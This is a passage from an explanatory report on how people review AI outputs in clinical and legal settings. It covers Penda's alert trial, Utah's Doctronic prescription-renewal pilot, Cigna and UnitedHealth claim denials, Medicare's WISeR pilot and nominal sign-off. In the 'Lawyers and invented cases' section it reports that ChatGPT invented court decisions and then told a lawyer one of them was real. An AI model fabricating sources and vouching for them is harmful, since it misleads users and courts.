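Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their patient counts suggest a reason. Because the trial randomised clinicians, the number of patients in each group at a given clinic depended on who worked there and how many people they saw. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the comparison group. The Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because the patients are sicker, the raw figures will make the tool look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics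 shows how this can happen:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 failures in 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse in the total, because three-quarters of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's statistical model avoids it by allowing each clinic its own failure rate. It also allows for differences between clinicians, so a few clinicians with unusually many failures affect the result less than they affect the raw total.

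The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that the tool helped, because the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

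The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. According to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The trial is consistent with the 2025 study. The trial's own panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 encounters and gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. Those improvements may have had little effect on patients because about 98% of them avoided treatment failure even without the tool. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care conditions clear up on their own.

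Two other differences may have weakened the effect. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas coaching had been a large part of the earlier rollout. The trial also began in the same chain of clinics four days after the 2025 study ended. During that study, clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. If some of them were in the trial's comparison group, they may have kept those habits.

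### A thousand red alerts

The trial also shows unusually directly how clinicians respond when an AI flags a problem. The panel reviewed 1,000 AI responses that had produced red alerts. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so, or 92% in total. It rated another 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The panel then judged whether each clinician's decision to follow the advice or not was justified.

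| What the clinician did | Alerts | Panel found it justified | Panel found it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses justified. Of the 716 it considered unjustified, 701 involved advice that the clinician had rejected or only partly followed, and 15 involved advice that the clinician had fully followed. The panel disagreed with about 12 outright rejections for every one it supported.

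This is the reverse of the over-acceptance seen in the experiments. These clinicians used their own judgement, and the panel thought they usually used it badly.

The panel's verdict may be too harsh, though. More than two-thirds of the responses judged unjustified were partial compliance, and some of those clinicians may have acted on the most important recommendation and skipped the others. A patient may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it, and the clinician might not have recorded this. The physicians also judged each decision in light of the AI's advice, which could have anchored them as it can anchor a clinician. They judged full compliance justified in 92% of cases, almost exactly the share of advice they considered safe. The review can't show how many patients would have done better if the clinician had complied.

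Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, and clinicians' comments in the 2025 study suggest some causes. One complained that prescribing an injection triggered red alerts even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others mentioned how many prompts they received and how the advice kept changing during a visit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed by NPR, found the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. If alerts are correct but rarely useful, a clinician can easily start dismissing them and miss an important one.

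Njeri also described an alert that worked. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert pointed to a check that took a few seconds and gave her evidence of her own, so she didn't have to decide whether to trust the AI. The marks on the Swedish mammograms had the same advantage.

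Clinicians may accept too much in some settings and too little in others because they choose the option that takes less work. Approving a drafted reply finishes the task, while accepting a red alert may mean asking more questions, ordering a test or changing a prescription. Neither of the Penda studies tested this explanation, but it would be easy to test by having the software prepare the corrected order, so that accepting good advice takes one click. The risk is that clinicians would then accept bad advice just as easily.

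The two projects also show why a team can't judge its reviewers by how often they override the AI. Swedish radiologists declined to recall 61% of the women the AI had flagged as extra high risk, and the programme still found more cancers without more false alarms. Penda's clinicians rejected only 23% of the red alerts outright, and the panel thought they were nearly always wrong to do so. To interpret an override rate, a team needs independent experts to judge a sample of the overridden cases, preferably before seeing the AI's advice.

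Penda could have raised compliance by making red alerts binding, but clinicians would then have had to act on the 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice too. It would be safer to ask clinicians for a short reason whenever they dismiss a red alert. The team could then tell whether the clinician did not have the time or the test, or had information about the patient that the AI lacked.

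## Records from deployed systems: what is escalated, who answers and what is missed

In a trial such as Penda's, a panel judges each decision, but only for the few months the trial lasts. After that, a product team depends on what the product records in ordinary use: which cases it escalated, who answered and what they decided. These records show delays and disagreements well but missed errors poorly, because a mistake that neither the AI nor the reviewer noticed leaves no entry.

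### The parts of an escalation path

Suppose that on a Friday evening, an AI handling repeat prescriptions learns that a patient on a blood thinner has started taking ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. The AI needs a trigger for passing the case on, which may be a listed danger like this one, a low confidence score or a request from the patient. It is better to send the case to a role that somebody fills at that hour than to a named doctor, who may be on holiday. The recipient needs a note of what the AI could not find out, along with the patient's own answers and records, since a summary alone would leave out anything the AI overlooked.

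The deadline should fall while someone can still reverse the decision. The recipient also needs the authority to stop the prescription, because a doctor who can only add a comment can't prevent the harm. If nobody answers in time, the case should go to someone else, and the product needs a safe default while it waits. Refusing is not always safe, since a patient who suddenly stops a blood thinner may have a stroke. The decision and the reason for it must reach both the product team and the doctor who normally treats the patient.

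In 2018, Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, software that estimated each emergency patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Emergency doctors were busy and already received many alerts, so the hospital gave the scores to its rapid response nurses instead. When a patient's risk was high, a nurse phoned the emergency doctor, who decided on treatment.

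Elish and Watkins studied this arrangement in *Repairing Innovation* (2020) and found that the nurses did a lot of work that the software's designers had not anticipated. A nurse from another department was telling a doctor about the doctor's own patient, which reversed the usual hierarchy. Nurses learned to read the patient's record before calling and to choose carefully when to speak and what to say. The doctor then heard from a colleague who had looked at the case, and this is harder to dismiss than a pop-up.

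The extra step takes time, and a nurse can filter out a real case along with the false alarms. The nurse also had no authority to order the treatment, so the path worked only if the doctor listened. Elish and Watkins's study is qualitative and can't show whether more patients survived, but it suggests that a hospital that copied the software without the nurses would be running a different system.

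### An alert system that missed most cases

The best-known example of excess alerts also involves sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis model built by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis.

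At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so precision was 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so recall was 33%. Doctors would also have learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 alerts.

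A hospital could have discovered the low precision from its own alert records, but the researchers found the low recall only because they also examined stays without an alert. Without that check, a manager might well have assumed that a system producing so many alerts was at least catching most sepsis cases.

These figures predate Epic's revised model, and newer products seem to do better. *Clinical Domain* reports that a different sepsis system at Cleveland Clinic found 46% more cases than the older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts, over more than 760,000 patient encounters, though the clinic itself supplied those numbers.

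### Utah's staged release

In a staged release, a team removes human review step by step as evidence accumulates. Utah has published unusually detailed documents about one such release. In January 2026, the state temporarily waived some of its licensing rules so that an AI from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The AI confirms the patient's identity, checks the prescription against Surescripts (a national network that records what pharmacies have dispensed), and asks about symptoms, side effects and other drugs. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

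The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is labeled a draft but has signatures from October 2025. The table compares the agreement and Doctronic's statements about the service with the parts of an escalation path.

| Part | What Utah and Doctronic have arranged |
|---|---|
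| Trigger | The case falls outside guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication, or Surescripts shows a newer prescription. A patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician. |
| Recipient | A Utah-licensed physician who works with Doctronic |
| Case file | The AI's interview and the dispensing history, but not necessarily the patient's health record |
| Deadline | Immediate attention for urgent cases; no time limit for the rest |
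| Authority | The physician decides whether to renew. |
| If nobody answers | No stated fallback, though Doctronic advertises physicians around the clock |
| Return of the result | Monthly reports to the state, with agreement rates and complaints |

The triggers are fairly vague, since the agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" without listing them. A second Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, is more specific. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must hand over at once if it detects suicidality, mania, pregnancy or a severe adverse effect, or if the patient asks for a person. A tester can write a case for each trigger and check whether the AI escalates it.

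Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that when Doctronic renews a prescription, it does not alert the doctor who originally prescribed the drug. It updates Surescripts, where the doctor's software may pick up the renewal, and otherwise relies on the patient to mention it. A doctor who was waiting for the prescription to run out before reconsidering it might not learn of the renewal.

The agreement sets out three phases. In phase one, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check than the agreement requires.

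Accounts also differ on the first threshold. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients, as does Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, gives 250 prescriptions in each drug class, as has a state spokesperson. Both versions could be right, because the head of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing. In practice the state seems to be counting by drug class, since the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, by which time a free and widely reported service would probably have had 250 patients.

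Doctronic's drug list has at least nine broad classes, so the stricter rule requires at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions instead of 250. It is also a better test, because the rule of three applies separately to each class, and 250 clean renewals spread over the whole list might include very few for blood thinners.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no targets it must meet. The state will therefore have to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. The product team with the groundedness score had the same problem, with lower stakes.

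The AI may not start new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled substances. Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs also leaves out injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) adds in a memo of 6 May that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin and several statins. The memo gives kidney and liver tests as examples of results that matter for those drugs.

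By October 2026, Utah had widened the experiment, which included pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, still described reducing human oversight as a plan, so Doctronic had probably not left phase one by then. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) had reported that Doctronic expected full automation soon. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to a year. The pilot would have needed that extension to continue past late October.

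### The medical board's objections

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that renewing a prescription is itself an expert check, because each refill requires a fresh look at the dose, side effects and interactions. Without that review, it said, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and it asked the state to suspend it immediately. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. He was particularly worried about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

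The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one, and concludes that the pilot already operates at the standard of care. It adds that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it fails to meet safety benchmarks, and invites the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates.

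This reply depends on how thorough the physicians' review was, and the state gave no evidence of that. In a memo two weeks later, the state noted that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with limited individual review. It argued that an AI therefore shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than the existing channels do. That is a fair answer to critics who compare the AI with an ideal consultation. But if physicians often approve refills with little scrutiny, the assurance that "a physician reviews every renewal" means less than it seems to.

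The case file is the other weak point, since Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed but not a new diagnosis or a worrying blood test. According to the memo, this missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. The state considered requiring the patient's health record or a video visit, but decided that Doctronic should recommend these options and record why patients decline. A strict requirement would shut out many people who have no regular doctor. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults don't have one.

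The doctors' objections led to better triggers. The memo proposes dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For blood thinners, it proposes that the AI ask about bleeding, recent procedures and drugs such as ibuprofen, and pass any "yes" to a physician. Patients would also need to see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year after that. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, the memo proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Interviews with practising doctors before the launch might have produced much the same rules. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

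### What the first figures show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

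Of every 100 requests, the AI escalated about 19.3 that needed a physician and 8.7 that did not. It recommended renewal in about 6.5 cases that the physician questioned. If each of those counts as a missed escalation, 25.8 requests needed a physician and the AI's recall was about 75%. Its precision was 69%. Escalating 28% of requests at random would have given a recall of 28%, so the AI was clearly better than chance at choosing which requests to escalate.

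The 75% figure assumes that the first physician's objections were correct. A second physician reviewed the disputed recommendations, and Yesil describes agreement as "climbing" to the often-quoted 97% after that review. According to Fierce Healthcare, 97% is the share of cases in which at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. By that measure, only 3% of recommendations were missed escalations, and recall rises to 90%.

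This second review could only improve the AI's score, because it covered the renewals that the first physician had disputed but not the ones they had approved. The second physicians upheld the objection on 3% of all recommendations. If they had reviewed every recommendation and objected to 9%, as the first physicians had, the other 6% would have been renewals that the first physician had approved. At least one of the two physicians would then have questioned 15% of the recommendations.

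| What counts as a missed escalation | Missed, per 100 requests | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any objection by the first physician | 6.5 | 75% |
| Only objections that the second physician upheld | 2.2 | 90% |
| An objection by either physician, if two had reviewed every renewal (estimate) | 10.8 | 64% |

On the same assumption, two physicians would agree on 88% of recommendations. This fits a claim in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because most requests are easy to approve, and the kappa between the two physicians would be only about 0.27.

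The true recall could be lower than any of these figures. Physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI never learned of a patient's new kidney disease, both reviewers could reasonably approve the renewal. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent evaluation, though according to Stanford Law School's account, none was planned as of March.

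In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. None of the reported disagreements had a risk rating above "minor-to-moderate", but Doctronic supplied those ratings, and they cover only cases where somebody disagreed. According to the page, the state does not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

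Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates too cautiously. The state has said it is in no hurry for this, and a calculation supports its caution. On the 75% count, the AI's d′ is about 1.9. If the company halved the needless escalations only by moving the threshold, recall would fall to about 62%, and missed escalations would rise from 6.5 to about 10 per 100 requests. To avoid this, Doctronic would have to make the AI better at distinguishing cases that need escalation from those that don't, perhaps by giving it access to laboratory results.

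### How to tell whether review is nominal

The physicians in Utah objected to 9% of recommendations, so they weren't approving everything, but that rate doesn't show how many bad renewals they let through. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that a human in the loop is not enough when clinicians can't reliably detect errors, receive too many outputs or lack the time to question them. A team can look for signs of these problems in its operating records, but each of the usual measures can mislead.

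Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. The team can time a few experts doing careful reviews, then count how many live approvals were faster than the fastest careful review. If a file takes a minute to read and a reviewer approves it in four seconds, the review was almost certainly nominal. Average times can hide these quick approvals. One reviewer might spend 60 seconds on every case, while another spends 10 seconds on nine cases out of ten and 510 seconds on the tenth, and both average a minute. The second reviewer may be sensibly concentrating on the risky cases or may be approving most cases with little review, and the times alone don't show which. A long time doesn't prove care, because a reviewer may have left the screen open to answer the phone. If managers set a minimum time, some reviewers will wait before clicking.

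The override rate combines three things that a team would rather know separately. If q is the share of drafts that are wrong, and H and F are the reviewer's hit and false alarm rates, then

override rate = q × H + (1 − q) × F.

Suppose 2% of drafts are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of them and objects to 1% of the correct drafts has an override rate of about 2.6%. A reviewer who catches only 10% and objects to 2.4% of the correct drafts has about the same rate but mainly creates extra work. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A rate of zero over hundreds of cases is more informative if the team knows from another source that some of the drafts were wrong.

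Blinded second review, in which another expert judges a random sample of cases without knowing what the first reviewer decided, can supply that knowledge. Utah's second review was not blinded, because the physician received only disputed cases and so knew that a colleague had objected. Ideally the second expert also works without seeing the AI's recommendation, since two reviewers who have seen it may make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

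The second expert makes mistakes too, and when errors are rare, wrong objections can outnumber the errors the expert finds. Suppose a reviewer has approved 1,000 drafts, 10 of which are wrong. A second expert who catches 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 3% of correct drafts will flag eight bad drafts and about 30 good ones. The apparent error rate is 3.8%, nearly four times the true rate of 1%. A third expert therefore has to settle the flagged cases. Even then, the two errors that the second expert missed stay hidden, as does anything absent from the case file.

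It helps to give the second expert the AI's draft as it was before the first reviewer edited it. The team can then use the same sample to measure both the AI's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate, and so tell whether overrides fell because the AI improved or because the reviewer became less attentive. As with seeded test cases, though, the sample will often contain too few wrong drafts to judge an individual reviewer.

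None of this covers cases that no reviewer saw. To check those, the team has to sample the outputs that the AI did not escalate. In phase three of Utah's plan, this sampling would be the main routine check by physicians. At the first five months' rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 renewals without prior review, including about 65 that a physician would have questioned. A 5–10% sample would contain three to six of those. The physicians would see them after the pharmacy had the prescription, and with monthly reviews, a patient on a 30-day renewal might already have taken most of the pills.

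A fixed percentage also gives a small program very little evidence. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample would be 50 cases. If none of those were harmful, the true rate of harmful renewals could still be up to about 6%. After a year with no harmful renewals in 600 sampled cases, that limit would fall to 0.5%, but only if the AI, the drug list and the patients had stayed much the same. A team can learn more from the same effort by sampling riskier cases more heavily, for example by reviewing all renewals of blood thinners and 2% of those for allergy tablets. It then has to weight the results by how common each group is, or the overall error rate will look far too high.

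### Oversight after launch

Utah's agreement at least provides for review after launch, which published accounts of clinical AI seldom mention. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was live.

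Yesil does not name the review, and concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. The finding as summarised doesn't support that. A hospital may have formal oversight that a study doesn't mention, particularly if the researchers wrote the study soon after launch, when there was little to report. Twelve studies are also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, they could plausibly include none that report formal oversight when as many as 22% of all such studies do.

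Because of this gap in reporting, a hospital that wants to copy one of these systems can't learn from the published account who should review the system's output in the second year, how many cases they should check, or what result should lead the hospital to switch it off.

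## Investigations, court cases and rules: sign-off without review

Companies seldom publish records of how carefully their reviewers work. Outsiders usually find out only when someone leaks documents, a judge orders a company to hand them over, or a campaign group sues a government agency for them. All three have happened in American health insurance. Lawyers who cited invented court decisions have also had to explain to judges what they did and didn't check.

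### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

In many American states, a company doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed refusals in batches for relatively cheap tests and procedures. Software had flagged these claims because they didn't match PXDX, Cigna's list of the tests it accepted for each diagnosis. Cigna built the system more than a decade earlier, and it seems to have needed little more than a lookup table, so this kind of failure doesn't require sophisticated AI.

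Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Company documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work in total for all the doctors. At five minutes per file, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, which is the work of about 75 full-time doctors for two months.

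A doctor who wanted to disagree had to find time to open the file. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases, though ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished slow doctors.

The company's costs probably explain more than the scorecards do. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, involving a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. A real review would have cost more than that, so the plan made financial sense only if the review was nominal. The patient bore most of the cost of a wrong refusal, so Cigna had little financial reason to prevent one.

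One of those patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX refusal, so it could learn little from appeals about the other 95%.

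Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that nobody lost care, since the reviews took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, but he also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

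The Hospitalist describes a lawsuit in which Cigna members allege that the company broke California's requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Neither this allegation nor ProPublica's investigation is a legal finding. ProPublica's documents are strong evidence of how quickly the doctors worked, but they don't show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong.

### UnitedHealth: what the physicians did is still in dispute

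UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool helps forecast the care a patient will need after leaving hospital. In 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued the company over its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide Medicare benefits. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse nursing care. The complaint also alleges that naviHealth disciplined employees who departed from the predictions, and that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. Even if that figure is right, it isn't the tool's error rate, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

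UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account, in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who examine each patient's clinical information. UnitedHealth says nH Predict helps people plan care and calls it a "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage decisions.

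On paper, this is a good escalation path, because only a physician can refuse care. Whether it works depends on how long physicians spend on each case, what information they see, and how coordinators choose which cases to refer. If a coordinator refers a patient mainly because the stay has outlasted the software's prediction, the software has strongly influenced the decision before the physician opens the file.

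No court has found that UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs allege. A judge dismissed several of their claims but let the contract claims continue, because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians. The company must also produce records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators, but not the tool's source code or data.

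The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The contractor and the software were both new, so the rise can't be attributed to nH Predict alone. According to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were still arguing in August about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

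### Lawyers and invented cases

*Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit over an injury from an airline serving cart, is an unusually well-documented example of nominal review. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience, researched a brief using ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca told the judge that he had read it for flow and grammar. He had not looked up any of the cases.

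Schwartz could easily have checked the cases. His firm had limited access to federal decisions, but he could have used another database or a law library. Instead, he asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. The airline's lawyers then reported that they couldn't find the cases. When the judge asked for copies, Schwartz and LoDuca filed text that ChatGPT had written.

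In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them. The firm disagreed and said it had made a good-faith mistake.

Later penalties have been heavier. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), one law firm sent another an outline containing AI-generated citations. The second firm used the outline in a brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. The retired judge handling the dispute ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. He wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked up the cases and found that some didn't exist. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, also in 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case because she thought fines were not deterring others.

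Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about content invented by AI. It held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American (Vaquill AI, 2026), an increase of about five a day. The total includes decisions about people who represented themselves, not only lawyers. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalled hoping that the publicity around the first case would "inoculate" other lawyers against the mistake.

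### WISeR: a clinician behind every refusal

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to ask permission before treating a patient. In January 2026, it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states, covering 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. Private companies use AI to help review these requests and claims. They earn a share of the spending they avert, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

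*WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the safeguards. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS audits the companies, and they lose their payment for any refusal that a patient or doctor gets overturned on appeal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense.

The launch went badly. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had received a spinal injection every quarter for years. When he arrived for one in February, he learned that he now needed approval. He had to come back for the injection, and the two trips took ten hours on the road. According to records that the digital-rights group EFF sued to obtain, one request went unanswered for 83 days, although the companies were supposed to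 respond within 72 hours. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six contractors. It told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters and that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions. Genzeon, which had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer, the fourth company. Before the launch, Innovaccer had told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

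None of this proves that WISeR's clinicians sign without reading. EFF's and Hanson's accounts of the records don't include the facts that would show whether the main safeguard works: how long a clinician spends on a refusal, what the clinician sees on screen and how often the clinician disagrees with the AI.

The payment rules are one reason those facts matter. According to EFF, a low quality score reduces a company's payment by only 5–10%. In an invented example, a company makes 1,000 correct refusals and 200 wrong ones of equal value, and appeals overturn 5% of the wrong ones. The company is paid for the remaining 1,190 refusals. After a 10% penalty, it receives the equivalent of full payment for 1,071, which is 7% more than it would have earned from the correct refusals alone. The example leaves out the cost of resubmissions and the risk that CMS will expel an inaccurate company, but it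 shows that the penalty could be too small to deter wrong refusals.

CMS may still be right that some of the care was wasteful. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study of the program's first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. The effect faded in the second quarter, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the procedures patients didn't get would have helped them.

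### How review fails, but not how often

Cases like these become public through unusual routes. Van Terheyden was a physician who kept appealing, and Avianca's lawyers had a professional reason to look up every citation. When a reviewer catches an error, there is usually no lawsuit or news story, so almost all case reports are about failures.

beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin's own warning that his database does not track the wider universe of fake citations. It also can't include the filings in which a lawyer found an invented case and deleted it. The rise from 712 to 2,184 could reflect more use of AI, more suspicious opponents or a more thorough search for decisions. Nor does the long list mean that lawyers check less carefully than insurers' doctors. Anyone with a legal database can prove that a case doesn't exist, while proving that an insurer wrongly refused a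 blood test took van Terheyden seven months.

### The moral crumple zone

The person who signed is the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish, who also studied the Sepsis Watch nurses, argued that the person nearest the machine in an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

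One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut, and they took much of the blame.

Toro-Tobon (2026) gives a medical example in *Clinician in the loop*, an article in The BMJ. A doctor examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Either choice can create problems for the doctor or the patient, but not for the tool's developer. If the doctor follows the AI, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to write a justification and reassure the patient, and they could be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

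Cigna's doctors fit the idea in part. The letters carried their names and not those of the people who designed the list and the scorecards, but the doctors were physicians who put their names to medical judgements they hadn't made. Schwartz doesn't fit it at all, since he chose the tool and could have checked its answers. Before blaming a reviewer, an investigator should find out whether that person had the information, time and authority to stop the error.

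### What the rules require

| Rule | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
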